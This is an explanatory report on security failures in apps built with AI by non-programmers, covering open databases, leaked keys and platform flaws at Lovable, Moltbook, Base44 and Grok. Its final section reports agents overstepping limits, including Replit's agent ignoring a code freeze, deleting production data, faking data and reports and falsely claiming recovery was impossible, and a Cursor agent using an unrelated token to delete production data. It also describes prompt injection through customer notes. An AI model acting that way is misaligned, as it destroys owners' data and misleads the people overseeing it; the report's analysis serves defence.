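# Security and safety failures in AI applications built by non-programmers

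## How people who do not program build and publish apps with AI

Since about 2025, people who cannot program have been able to describe an app in ordinary language and have an AI system write it, attach a database and put it on the web. Building software this way, and accepting the AI's code largely unread, is commonly called vibe coding. Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Practice*, credit the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with popularizing the term in early 2025. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, distinguish vibe coding from ordinary AI-assisted programming by who makes the decisions. A developer who uses an assistant still designs the app and reviews the code, whereas in vibe coding the AI system does most of the writing and oversight, and the person supplies goals and feedback.

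When an app stores other people's names, bookings or payments, someone has to decide where to keep the data, who may read it, where to store the app's credentials for other services, and whether strangers can open the app. Professional developers make these decisions themselves or can at least check them. Makers, meaning people who build an app with AI without being able to write or review its code, usually cannot. The decisions are then left to the AI system or a default setting, or are never made. For example, an official vulnerability record from 2025 describes sites generated by the company Lovable whose user data any stranger could read.

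Lovable is also the source of most public figures on use. It launched in November 2024, and *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (Lovable, 2026) reports more than 60 million projects by August 2026 and users at nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500. In November, Verna (2026), who is responsible for growth at the company, wrote in *How did Lovable grow so fast?* that users were starting 1.2 million projects a week and that apps made with Lovable were getting more than a billion visits a month. The weekly figure works out to roughly 170,000 projects a day, up from about 100,000 in early 2026, the figure Deng and colleagues cite.

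Many projects, though, never become public apps. Of the 8,695 open-source web apps that Deng and colleagues collected, 984 (11%) were live on the internet. If the same share held for Lovable, some 136,000 new apps would go public each week, but this is a rough estimate because people who post their code openly may publish apps more or less often than others. *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance* (Knight, 2026) reports that AI agents now create about 60% of new databases on Supabase, a database service that many AI-built apps use. It also reports that employees in sales and human resources ship apps that used to need experienced engineers. The usage figures for Lovable and Supabase are the companies' own counts.

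### Three kinds of product

The simplest way for a maker to build an app is to describe it to an app platform, such as Lovable, Replit or Base44, which writes, hosts and publishes it. A single company controls the AI system, the database, the publishing screen and every default setting, so it could in principle check each app before publishing it.

Coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, are AI systems that write code, run commands and edit files by themselves, often on the maker's own computer. The model runs within a harness, the software that gives it tools, standing instructions and checks. The database and the web host may come from other companies, chosen by the maker or suggested by the agent, so sometimes no single company sees the whole app.

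Some makers assemble an agent from ready-made parts instead of building an app. In a builder such as Microsoft's Copilot Studio, they pick a model, write its instructions in plain language and connect it to a mailbox, a calendar or a customer file. There may be hardly any code to review, so the important things to check are which texts the agent reads and what it can do after reading them.

These categories overlap. An app built on a platform can contain AI features, and it can offer its data and functions to other people's agents through a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server, which uses a standard for connecting AI systems to tools. Lovable's automatic checks flag apps that offer an MCP server without requiring a sign-in.

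### A booking app, from description to database

Suppose a hairdresser wants her customers to book appointments online. She opens Lovable and types that customers should be able to log in, choose a time and see their own bookings. A few minutes later she has something that looks like an app.

The booking app has three parts. Code in the customer's browser draws the pages. Code on a server, a computer that the customer does not control, does the work that needs protection, such as charging a card. The database stores the bookings. The boundary between the browser and the other two parts matters most for security. Anyone can inspect, change or bypass the code in their own browser, so Lovable tells its users that browser code should never make security decisions. If the app only hides a button from ordinary customers, a customer can bypass the page and still attempt the button's action. Moving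 code to the server is not enough by itself, because an outsider can call a server function directly. The function has to check who is calling and whether they have permission to do what they are requesting.

The hairdresser has by now settled where her customers' data is stored, probably without noticing. When a request needs a database or a login, Lovable switches on a built-in backend that runs on Supabase's open-source software. It stores the data in the region closest to the maker, and nobody can move it afterwards. Lovable offers three settings for each of these actions: always allow, ask each time and never allow. The default is "always allow" for creating the backend, reading and adding data, changing the database's structure and access rules, and configuring the login. These settings are agent permissions, which determine what data an AI agent can read and what actions it can take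 without further approval.

Controlling who can read an app's data requires both authentication and access control. Authentication checks who a user is, which a login page does. Access control determines what each user, identified or anonymous, may read or change. Someone who asks for a login can easily assume they have asked for both. Lovable's tutorial on building a customer-management tool entirely by prompting first creates the tables for clients, deals and invoices, then adds a login in a step titled "Make it secure". The sample prompt requires users to log in before opening the dashboard but doesn't specify which users may read which clients' records.

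Lovable fills that gap with its own basic access rules and advises makers to review them before real data exists. This advice is hard for the hairdresser to follow because she can't tell a good rule from a bad one. The app's appearance doesn't help her either. Waseem and colleagues, who build software professionally, found that their AI tools produced polished prototypes that seemed nearly ready for release, but the requirements the tools drew up most often left out matters such as security, performance and reliability.

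### What the database returns

These rules, called row-level security (RLS), decide who may read or change each row of a database table. Suppose a bookings table has three rows, one each for Ana, Ben and Chloe. When Ana logs in and opens the page "My bookings", the page requests the bookings table from the database, and code in her browser picks out the row with her name and displays it.

| State of the table | Rows the database returns to Ana | What Ana's page shows |
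|---|---|---|
| RLS off | All three | Her booking |
| RLS on, no rule | None | Nothing |
| RLS on, a rule that is always true | All three | Her booking |
| RLS on, a rule that the row's owner must be the logged-in user | Only hers | Her booking |

The example assumes that logged-in users hold a grant on the table, which is the general right to use it. The database checks grants before rules, and a request without a grant fails with an error. The assumption often holds. According to Supabase's *Row Level Security*, a new table in an existing project starts with every privilege granted, even to visitors who have not signed in, and adding rules later does not revoke those privileges.

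Once the grant is in place, the rows a request returns depend on PostgreSQL, the database software Supabase runs on. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* explains that without RLS, all rows are equally open to anyone with access to the table. With RLS on, a table without rules returns no rows, a state known as "default-deny". Supabase compares a rule to a filter that the database automatically adds to every request. When Ana's page requests all bookings, the database returns only the rows whose owner is Ana. A rule written `using (true)` is always true, so every row passes the filter.

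Ana's page looks finished in every state except default-deny, which leaks no data but leaves the page empty. She will see the empty page and ask the AI system to fix it. An always-true rule and the correct rule would both fill the page, and she couldn't tell from her screen which one the system had used. With the always-true rule, even a careful maker who created a second test customer and logged in as each would see only that customer's booking and conclude that the app was working properly, because the extra rows reach the browser without appearing on the page.

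Automatic checks also have trouble detecting this mistake, because an always-true rule is correct for some tables, such as those listing opening hours or prices. Whether the rule is a mistake depends on what the table is for. PostgreSQL by default combines several rules on the same table with "or", so adding a correct rule beside a forgotten always-true rule doesn't restrict what users can read, and Ana still gets three rows. A view, which is a saved query that behaves like a table, normally bypasses the rules of the table underneath it. Supabase recommends separate rules for reading, adding, changing and deleting rows, along with automated tests that try every operation as the owner, as another logged-in user and as a visitor who has not signed in. These tests would catch the leak in the example because they check what the database returns, regardless of what the page shows.

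### Keys and the publish button

Ana's browser also needs a key to reach the database. Supabase's *API keys* explains that a key identifies the app that is calling, while the login identifies the person. An app has two kinds of key. Every visitor's browser may hold a public key, but a secret key must stay on the server because it gives access to everything. Without RLS, anyone with the public key can reach all the app's data. Supabase's *Securing your data* treats the public key as safe to expose only with RLS enabled, and the secret key as never safe to expose, because it bypasses RLS. Even correct rules therefore can't protect the data once a secret key has leaked. Supabase refuses secret keys sent from a browser, but a thief can use one from other software.

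When the hairdresser asks Lovable to add online payment, the payment company gives her a private key, and Lovable prompts her to enter it in a protected store on the server. The key could instead go in a settings file, where any value whose name begins with `VITE_` becomes part of the code that every browser downloads. Lovable reserves that prefix for values that are safe to make public. Whether the key stays secret can therefore depend on its name in a file she will never open.

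Then she publishes, which takes two clicks. Lovable suggests a web address, and on a new public site the audience row reads "Visible to anyone with the link". Published apps are public by default, according to Lovable's help page *Can I restrict who can access my published app?* On Replit, published apps are public by default in a personal workspace and private by default in an organization's workspace.

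Public is the right setting for a salon's app because customers have to reach it. A public app is dangerous when the data behind it is also public, which the audience setting does not show. Lovable controls access to the project (its code, chat history and unpublished changes) separately from access to the published app, so a maker can have a private project and an app that anyone can open.

While the publishing window is open, Lovable checks the app's database rules and the software packages it uses. A deeper review of the code runs only if the maker starts it. If critical findings remain, a new window lets the maker view them, have the AI system try to fix them, or choose "Publish anyway". Findings do not block publishing unless a setting that an owner or administrator controls is turned on. New workspaces on the Enterprise plan start with that setting on, so the customers most likely to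 employ security staff are blocked by default, while other makers only get a warning. Replit also scans every app before publishing, and a setting determines whether critical vulnerabilities stop the process.

Replit also tells users that they own the code its agent generates, are responsible for it, and should read it before release, especially the parts that handle logins and data. Makers by definition cannot follow this advice, though it is sensible for programmers.

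The risk continues after publishing. The bookings are now production data, meaning real users' live data rather than test copies. On Lovable, changes to an app's pages go live only when the maker publishes again, but changes to the database's structure take effect in the live app as soon as she accepts the draft that contains them.

### Agents that read what strangers write

Suppose the hairdresser then adds an AI assistant that reads customers' booking notes and answers their emails. The model receives her instructions and the customers' words together as text. A customer, or someone posing as one, can write a command in a note, and the model may carry it out. This attack is called prompt injection, and it happens when a language model follows instructions in an outsider's text that it was given as data. The attacker doesn't need a flaw in the code or a stolen key.

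How much harm follows depends on the agent's permissions. An assistant that can only look up opening hours can reveal little, but one that can read every booking and send email can send the customer list to a stranger. Good database rules may not help, because an assistant that runs on the server with the secret key bypasses RLS and can read Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's rows. Permissions also matter when there is no attacker, since a coding agent that can run commands on production data can delete it by mistake.

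One safeguard is to ask the maker to approve each risky action, as Lovable's "ask each time" setting does. This works only if the maker is present and understands the question. Supabase is designing for agents that work without human intervention. Harold Giménez, its vice president of product and technology, told Knight's outlet that this is what the company wants, and that it raises the problem of how to secure what no human is looking at.

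### Where a guardrail can sit

A guardrail is a safeguard that should stop a failure without relying on the maker's expertise. It can be part of the platform, the model or the tooling. Waseem and colleagues group their advice similarly, by model, process and platform, and add levels for the organization and its environment.

Platform guardrails are the defaults and hard limits of the service that hosts the app or its data, such as RLS that is on from the start, a publishing step that refuses an app with an open table, and Supabase's rejection of secret keys sent from a browser. They apply to every app on that service and to none elsewhere. A guardrail in the model is a trained habit, such as writing an owner-only rule for a bookings table when the maker has asked only for bookings. The habit is present wherever the model is used, but the model may not always apply it. Tooling covers the harness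 and whatever surrounds it, including standing instructions about security, approval prompts, limits on which commands an agent may run, and scanners that test the code as the agent writes it. On an app platform, the company chooses all of this tooling. With a coding agent, much of it depends on what the maker has installed, and therefore on the maker's expertise.

A guardrail should count as preventing a failure only if it reduces the number of published apps with that failure. A platform could double the number of findings it displays without changing any live app, if makers choose "Publish anyway". Replit has a package firewall that blocks malicious software packages before they download, and scans that report problems for somebody to fix. The firewall prevents a narrow range of failures, while the effect of the scans depends on what people do with the reports, which one can learn only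 by examining the apps afterwards. A block also stops only what its underlying check can detect. Lovable describes its automated database checks as "not a full audit".

### Who counts as a non-programmer

Most of the evidence on app security does not identify who made the apps. Researchers find apps by the traces that a tool leaves behind, and they cannot tell from those traces how skilled the tool's user was.

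Deng and colleagues used one of the more careful methods. They searched GitHub, the main public site for sharing code, for traces of Claude Code and Lovable, and found 74,800 projects. They removed trivial, oversized and poorly documented projects, then kept only those in which an AI system had made the first contribution, at least 90% of all later contributions and at least 90% of the lines of code. This left 9,041 projects. The filter establishes that AI wrote the app, but not that the person who made it cannot program. A software engineer with twenty years of experience passes it if Claude Code writes all the code. Waseem and colleagues, for example, are researchers and working developers who vibe-code their prototypes. The sample also leaves out people who have never heard of GitHub, such as a hairdresser who builds an app with AI.

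Lovable says that 80% of its builders are non-technical, a figure that Stan (2026), in *Lovable*, notes is self-reported. "Non-technical" is also a looser term than "unable to review code", since a product manager who has worked with programmers for years might accept the label and still know what a secret key is. The figure makes it likely that a random Lovable app comes from a maker, but it does not show whether any particular app does, and it does not apply to Claude Code or Codex.

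It is hard to say which way the mixture distorts the results. Experienced developers may spot an open table that a maker would miss, so a mixed sample would understate how often makers' apps fail. But they may also attempt larger apps, with more tables, more keys and more that can go wrong. A finding about "Lovable apps" or "vibe-coded apps" is evidence about makers specifically only if the researchers asked the builders about their skills. Otherwise, it is evidence about what everyone who uses the tool produces with it.

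## Reported cases of open databases and leaked keys

In the best-documented leaks from AI-built apps, much as with the hairdresser's bookings table, the pages look right but anyone can read the database behind them. Some faults are in a single app's code, its database rules or the place where it keeps a key. These expose only that app, and its owner can fix them. Other faults are in the platform's own software, which all apps on the service share, and even a careful maker can neither see nor fix them. Who has to act therefore depends on whether the leak comes from the app or the platform, and Lovable and the people who report flaws in its apps have argued about this since the first large case.

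### Open tables on Lovable's showcase

On March 20, 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked in developer relations at Lovable's competitor Replit, was looking at a Lovable-built site that turned LinkedIn profiles into personal web pages. He found that he could obtain the email addresses of about 500 of its users. The table of users had no row-level security, though Palmer recounts in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that he first blamed the key in the site's browser code, which was only the public key. He raised the problem with Lovable on X. By his account, the company denied it, then deleted its posts and took the site down for a time.

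The next day Palmer and a colleague, Kody Low, tested 1,645 apps from a showcase of projects made with Lovable. Their script opened each homepage and checked whether the database would return more than the page had requested. In 170 apps, or 10.3%, the database did. The exposed data included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services such as Google's Gemini. A stranger could use those keys to run up charges on the owner's account. Lovable's own showcase site had the same gap, which Palmer and Low used to obtain the list of apps.

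The 10.3% figure is a rough measure. The script checked only homepages and never logged in, so it missed tables used only on pages behind a login. But the test, as Palmer describes it, counted every table that returned all its rows, and some of those may have been meant to be public. The apps were showcase projects, presumably more polished than most, and nobody recorded whether the people who built them could program.

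Palmer's formal notice, *CVE-2025-48757*, helps explain why so many tables were open. Supabase switched RLS on by default for tables created by hand in its dashboard, but not for tables created with written database commands. An AI system that builds a database by writing commands would therefore miss this default. RLS also works on whole rows, according to the notice. If a row holds both a public username and private payment details, a rule that lets visitors see the username also lets them see the payment details. The remedy is to put the private details in a separate table with its own rules, but a maker is unlikely to know that anyone has to make this design decision.

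Palmer emailed Lovable on March 21. The company confirmed receipt three days later, but Palmer says it sent no further reply. On April 14 an engineer at Palantir, a data-analysis company, independently published the same finding. Albergotti (2025) reports in *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* that the engineer took 47 minutes to collect personal debts, home addresses and keys from sites that Lovable recommended. Palmer and Low then told Lovable they would publish in 45 days. During that time Lovable released a security scan, but Palmer says it checked only whether a table had any rule, not whether the rule was right.

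On May 24 Palmer returned to the site where he had started, which was now a paid product maintained by a Lovable employee. The database rules seemed to work for logged-in users, but anyone could still read everything and add new records without signing in. Palmer added a record marked as paid without paying. The site's owner had been warned two months earlier and presumably had better access to Lovable's expertise than an ordinary customer.

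### A score of 9.3 and a dispute

The flaw was publicly recorded on May 29, 2025, as CVE-2025-48757, its number in an international catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has no severity score of its own in its entry, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025). The score of 9.3 out of 10 that news stories often give appears in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and in *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) from Intruder, a security vendor, which labels it a secondary score.

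The score combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage can follow. This flaw scores high because an attacker can exploit it over the internet, without having an account or tricking anyone into clicking, and can read a great deal of confidential data. The published score reflects only a limited ability to change data. The score measures how serious the flaw is in an app that has it, not how many apps have it.

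NVD tags the entry "Disputed". Lovable objects that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". This objection concerns who should have protected the tables and does not contradict the finding that they were open.

Lovable's position has some merit, because the owner of an app knows which data is private and the platform often has to guess. Albergotti, who is otherwise critical of the company, grants that since the early web, law and custom have held online services responsible for security, not the tools people used to build them. But Lovable had told its customers in April that their sites were "pretty much guaranteed to be secure", and had promised to help people who "don't know anything about security". The same series of posts recommended a human security review for sensitive data, but a maker who believed the promise had little reason to pay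 for one.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied that nobody can expect novices to audit low-level security settings, and that a tool that makes publishing easy should make it hard to expose data by accident. He was criticizing a rival, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Making novices responsible for security doesn't protect an exposed database table if they can't tell a good access rule from a bad one.

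Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the security company SentinelOne, told Albergotti that browsers should not access the database directly, and that a server should work out what each user may see and fetch only that. "The odds of doing it correctly are extremely low," he said of direct access. Palmer's script found no open tables in nearly 90% of the showcase apps, but some of those apps may have had no database, and the script checked only their homepages, so the test neither confirms nor refutes Stamos's claim.

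Palmer's notice to Lovable cites the Palantir engineer's post as evidence that people were already exploiting the flaw. The post shows that an outsider took private data from live apps, but this was a public demonstration, and Palmer cites no theft by criminals.

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch, became famous within days in January 2026. Its founder wrote on X, "I didn't write a single line of code", and explained that he had a vision of the technical architecture and AI made it real. Moltbook is clearly a case of vibe coding, but it is less certain that a non-programmer built it, because the founder may well be able to read code.

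In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz reports that it browsed the site like an ordinary visitor and within minutes found the database key in the browser code. Again, the key was public and RLS was missing, so anyone with the key could read and change every table. Wiz counted about 4.75 million exposed records.

The most quoted number is 1.5 million tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account. The tokens belonged to only about 17,000 people, who had registered 88 agents each on average, so the number overstates how many people the leak affected. Wiz also found 35,000 email addresses. One open table listed 29,631 people who had signed up for early access to another product and perhaps never used the social network.

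The agents' 4,060 private conversations were also open. Some contained working credentials for other services, including OpenAI keys that agents had sent to each other in plain text, so a missing setting in one app exposed accounts at unrelated companies. Strangers could also edit any post, so an attacker could have planted instructions for the thousands of agents that read the site.

Moltbook's team responded quickly but needed four rounds of repairs. Wiz reported the open tables at 22:06 UTC on January 31. By 23:29 the team had secured three of them, including the one with the tokens, and at 00:13 it secured the messages and votes. Wiz then found that it could still rewrite posts. After the team fixed that, Wiz found more open tables, including the early-access list. The team made the last repair at 01:00, less than three hours after the report.

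When a database is repaired one finding at a time, as in these rounds, whatever the finder has not yet noticed stays open. Turning on RLS for every table at the start would have closed all the gaps at once. It would probably also have broken much of the site until someone wrote the rules to let legitimate users back in, a hard choice for the owner of an app that has just become famous.

Wiz says it deleted the data it had accessed. It reports no malicious use, but a second researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same open database, so other people could have found it too. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that the exposure was "very simple" and that the company had seen it in many other vibe-coded apps, but he gave no count.

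### A login check that worked backwards

In February 2026 Taimur Khan, a technology entrepreneur, examined an AI-based education app hosted on Lovable. The app's owner has not been named. Lovable had featured the app on its Discover page, where it had more than 100,000 views. According to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*, Khan found 16 vulnerabilities, six of them critical. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts. Some of the students were at UC Berkeley and UC Davis, and some users were probably minors.

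The worst flaw was in the function that checked whether a visitor was logged in. Its logic was reversed, so the app admitted anonymous visitors and blocked authenticated users. In the showcase apps and Moltbook, by contrast, a protection was missing. SC Media reports that a stranger could have read records, deleted accounts and sent bulk email. It also reports Khan's more general point that code can be flawed when builders, whether human or AI, do not explicitly set up protections such as RLS.

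A reversed check is harder for an automatic scan to catch than a missing one, because a scan that looks only for the presence of a check will find one. A single request from a visitor without an account would have exposed the mistake, but makers are unlikely to try this because they are usually logged in to their own apps. The TechRadar headline *Vibe coding service Lovable accused of hosting malware-ridden apps* is misleading, because the article describes vulnerabilities, which are openings an attacker could use, not malicious software.

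Khan reported the flaws through Lovable's support channel, and The Next Web says the company closed his ticket without a response. According to *Supabase and Lovable*, Rankiteo's summary of press coverage, Lovable said it received a proper disclosure only on February 26 and acted within minutes. Lovable also said that it did not host the database and that the app's owner was making repairs. The two accounts are compatible if Lovable does not regard a support ticket as a proper disclosure.

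Lovable also maintained, as it did when it disputed the CVE, that users must deal with security problems before they publish. That position is weaker here because Lovable had promoted the app to its own visitors. It could have checked the app when selecting it for display, an opportunity it doesn't have with the thousands of projects it never looks at. Khan showed what an intruder could have done, but it is unknown whether anyone did it.

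### Two reports from November 2026

Some Lovable apps still had open databases a year and a half after Palmer's discovery. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) describes an investigation by Crissy Field, a Hamburg security firm, and the German newspaper Handelsblatt. One of the apps was a forum that let anyone read more than 80,000 profiles and more than 200,000 chat messages without logging in. Crissy Field found the apps in web archives from December 2025 to September 2026, so the forum was online well after Lovable introduced its first security scan, though it may have been built before then.

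The other report concerns apps that were exposed without any database rule failing. The chatbot Grok has a mode that turns a prompt into a working app and publishes it from the same conversation. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the security firm Claroc could open many of these apps without signing in. Many were harmless, but others contained a hospital's staff roster, a clinical briefing on a patient in intensive care and a company's internal sales map.

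These apps were open because of their sharing settings, and strangers could discover their addresses. Responsibility is therefore harder to assign than in the Moltbook case. The creators could have chosen a narrower audience before entering real data. But the platform designs the sharing screen, and someone who makes a small tool for colleagues may reasonably think that a link sent only to them is private. Even perfect row-level rules would not have protected the hospital roster if the app showed it to every visitor.

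### When the platform is at fault

The Base44 case of July 2025 is the clearest example of a failure that no customer could have prevented. Base44, which the website company Wix had recently bought, offered three settings for who could use an app. The default and a setting labelled "private" with a beta login both let anyone register. Only the third, which required a company's single sign-on (the system through which employees log in to all their work software), limited an app to invited people.

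Wiz found a way around this last setting. Base44's registration functions accepted new users without checking whether the app allowed them, so a stranger could register with only the app's identifier, which was not secret. Wiz confirmed the bypass on several companies' apps, including internal chatbots and human resources tools that held personal data. Customers who had chosen the strictest protection available were also exposed, and they could not have prevented this with better prompts or a review of their own code.

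Wiz reported the fault on July 9 and verified the repair the next day. A shared platform concentrates risk, but it also allowed Base44 to protect every app at once by changing its own software, with no action needed from customers. In the notice about the open tables on Lovable, Palmer lists no fixed version and urges users to review their own rules.

Wiz writes that Wix confirmed there was no evidence of past abuse. Wix itself said, more cautiously, that it had found no evidence "so far" and was still investigating.

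The Lovable exposure of 2026 is less clear-cut, partly because the company changed its explanation within a day. On April 20 the press reported posts on X by an anonymous researcher, @weezerOSINT, who had used a free account to read other customers' source code, database credentials and conversations with Lovable's AI. *Lovable denies mass data breach* (Dharampal-Hornby, 2026) notes that the conversations included names, email addresses and dates of birth, and that the researcher's screenshots appeared to support the claim. Lovable replied, "We did not suffer a data breach," and blamed unclear documentation of the word "public". That evening it conceded that the reply had not properly addressed its mistake.

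The Stack quotes Lovable's longer account. Until May 2025, a project marked "public" exposed both its code and its chats, much as a public GitHub project exposes its code. Lovable realized that many users thought "public" referred only to the finished app. By December 2025 it had made projects and chats private by default. In February 2026, while reorganizing its permissions software, it accidentally made the chats of public projects readable again.

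The often-quoted 48 days run from March 3, when the researcher filed a report with Lovable's bug bounty program, to April 20. If the chats reopened in February, they were readable for more than 48 days. HackerOne, which handled the reports, closed them without passing them on because its staff believed the chats were meant to be public. Lovable says it made the chats private again immediately after the story became public.

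The researcher gave a different account, saying that Lovable had added ownership checks for new projects but left old ones open. As evidence, he compared two projects by the same developer. The server refused him access to the one from April 2026 but gave him the full code of an older one, which the developer had edited ten days earlier. Lovable admits that the chats were open by accident but treats the code of public projects as public by design.

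The Next Web describes how this exposure could also affect a project's users. The source code of one nonprofit's app contained database credentials, and the exposed data included people's names, job titles and customer numbers from a payment service. The data was exposed because the Lovable platform let strangers read the code and the app kept its credentials there. If the credentials had been in a protected store on the server, reading the code would not have revealed them. Chats carry a similar risk, since people paste error messages and passwords into them when they ask the AI for help. None of these reports identifies a criminal who used the data.

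| Case | Where the fault lay | Who could repair it | From report to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable showcase apps, 2025 | Database rules of each app | Each owner | No general repair after 69 days, when Palmer published |
| Moltbook, 2026 | Database rules of the app | Moltbook's team | Under 3 hours |
| Education app, 2026 | Login logic of the app | The owner | Under way when Lovable commented |
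| Base44, 2025 | Shared registration software | Base44 | Within 24 hours |
| Lovable projects and chats, 2026 | Shared permissions software | Lovable | 48 days for the chats |

Moltbook's team and Base44 each accepted the reported fault as their own and fixed it within a day. Lovable at first considered the open tables its customers' responsibility, and its bug bounty partner considered the open chats intended behavior. In both cases, the data stayed readable during the dispute over what the product was supposed to do. The location of the fault does not explain these differences in speed.

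### How far single cases can be trusted

The case reports are strong evidence of how these leaks happen, because Palmer and Wiz read data from live apps and changed records rather than only inferring a weakness from the code. The Moltbook repair also served as a test of the cause. Wiz had altered a post to prove that it could, and after the team added rules to block writing, Wiz could not change the post back.

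The reports are much weaker evidence of how common the leaks are. Researchers looked at apps that were on a showcase, suddenly famous or featured by the platform, and apps in which they found nothing rarely make the news. Palmer and Low also worked for a competitor of Lovable, and Wiz sells security products. These interests affect which companies come under scrutiny, but they do not make the findings false, and Lovable does not contest in its formal dispute that the tables were open. Apps that connect the browser directly to Supabase are also easy to test from outside, so they may be overrepresented compared with apps whose flaws are behind a server.

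The Next Web calls Lovable "representatively insecure", meaning that its failures are typical of vibe coding platforms. Three incidents at one company are not enough to show this. Palmer's figure of 170 apps comes with the total number tested, but all the apps came from one platform's showcase in March 2025.

Harm to users is even harder to count, because a thief who copies an open table has no reason to announce it, and a small app's owner may keep no record of who read its data. Albergotti found makers on X and Reddit who said that attackers had targeted their apps soon after they published them. One wrote in March 2025, "Guys, I'm under attack", and added that he was not technical and was taking longer than usual to work out what was happening. Such posts make it likely that some misuse occurs, but outsiders cannot check them.

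The cases also don't show whether professionals would have done better. Wiz lists a data leak at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory with professional engineers, among similar flaws it had found earlier. Albergotti notes that experienced developers also get database rules wrong. Stamos told him that when he was Facebook's security chief, the company used more computing power on deciding which user could see what than on anything else. A fair comparison would run the same tests on AI-built and human-written apps of similar age that hold similar data.

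## Reported cases of agents that deleted data or followed hidden instructions

When an AI agent deletes an app's data, the owner usually notices within hours, whereas the owner of a leaking app may never learn that a stranger has copied its data. Several owners have published detailed accounts of what the agent did and which permission allowed it. Most public evidence about prompt injection, by contrast, comes from researchers attacking agents that they set up themselves. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 reports, counts harm as real only if a real party suffered it. Some reports fall between real harm and a demonstration because they describe an exposure, in which an agent in a live system holds a dangerous permission but has not yet done damage with it.

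### The Replit deletion

Jason Lemkin is an investor and the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. In July 2025 he spent nine days building an app for that community on Replit, whose AI agent wrote the code. He wanted "a commercial grade app", according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. He enjoyed the first week. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used and spent $607.70 in three and a half days, on top of his $25 monthly plan.

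On July 18 Lemkin complained that the agent had been hiding bugs behind invented data and false reports. He had also declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing without his permission. During the freeze the agent deleted the production database, which by SaaStr's count held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

SaaStr writes that the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters during the freeze. The Register quotes the same number alongside a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 fictional people, so it is unclear which instruction Lemkin repeated eleven times. The freeze was only an instruction in the chat, so the agent could still change the database. On July 20, Lemkin reported that it had broken another freeze within seconds.

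The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he could not get the data back, because Replit's rollback function did not cover databases and every earlier version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and had his data back by July 19. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already said a rollback reverses database changes, but SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on the subject. A maker who relied on the agent for technical advice could have given up on recoverable data. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he would now challenge such a statement.

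The agent's explanation of the deletion may also be wrong. SFist (2025) and other outlets reported that it had "panicked", a word the agent used when Lemkin questioned it. A language model can write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to the command, and this agent was wrong about the rollback around the same time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, provided better evidence when he confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data. He said this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible".

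The deletion was possible because the draft and live versions of the app shared one database, so an agent with permission to change test data could also change production data. SaaStr admits it never occurred to the team that the two versions could share a database. Within days, Replit announced separate databases.

Wang, Alam and colleagues tested this explanation in *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) by rebuilding the situation offline. They gave agents a code freeze, a broken search function to repair and a set of automatic tests that recreated the table of executives each time they ran. The tests used the production database in one version and a temporary database in the other. Current models wiped the production records in about half of the sessions with the production database and in none of the 15 sessions with the temporary one. An agent could wipe the records by running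 the tests to check its repair, without issuing a command to delete anything.

The experiment shows that a shared database is enough to cause this kind of loss. The researchers did not have the company's logs, so they could not confirm that Replit's agent ran a test, and SaaStr says the agent reacted to empty search results.

It is also uncertain whether Lemkin counts as a non-programmer. Fortune calls him both a software engineer and a tech entrepreneur, while SaaStr presents the project as an attempt to build "without a developer". He was at least working as a non-programmer would. The harm to the data was the platform agent's mistake, not his, and the loss lasted only about a day.

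### Live data lost in 2026

The next widely reported deletion happened to Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, which offers courses in data engineering. According to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he started out as a Java developer and covers Terraform, the tool involved in the deletion, in his curriculum. Terraform creates and removes servers and databases in the cloud, and it keeps a "state file" listing everything it manages.

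*How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (Grigorev, 2026) describes an incident on February 26, 2026, when Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a new website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent advised him to keep the site separate from the live course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The state file, Terraform's record of the existing platform, was still on his old computer, so Terraform began to build duplicates. He stopped it and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

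While the agent worked, Grigorev copied over the old state file so that the agent could compare the two sets. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, so Terraform's list now included the live platform. It then proposed destroying everything on the list, because that would be cleaner than removing items one by one. Grigorev thought this seemed logical and let it proceed. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the live platform was deleted because the agent later replaced the state file.

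The command deleted two and a half years of students' homework and projects, along with the automatic backups. AWS staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it after 24 hours. The agent could run destructive commands on live systems, and the database had no protection against deletion. Grigorev now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself. That remedy suits an engineer, but Grigorev is an engineer and still misjudged what the command would do that night.

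Two months later, an agent destroyed a company's data using a key that nobody had given it for that purpose. The company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Crane, recounts the case in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. On April 24, 2026, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in staging, a copy of the system meant for testing. When a credential did not match, the agent tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It used an access token, a kind of secret key, from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the production database and, apparently, the backups stored with it.

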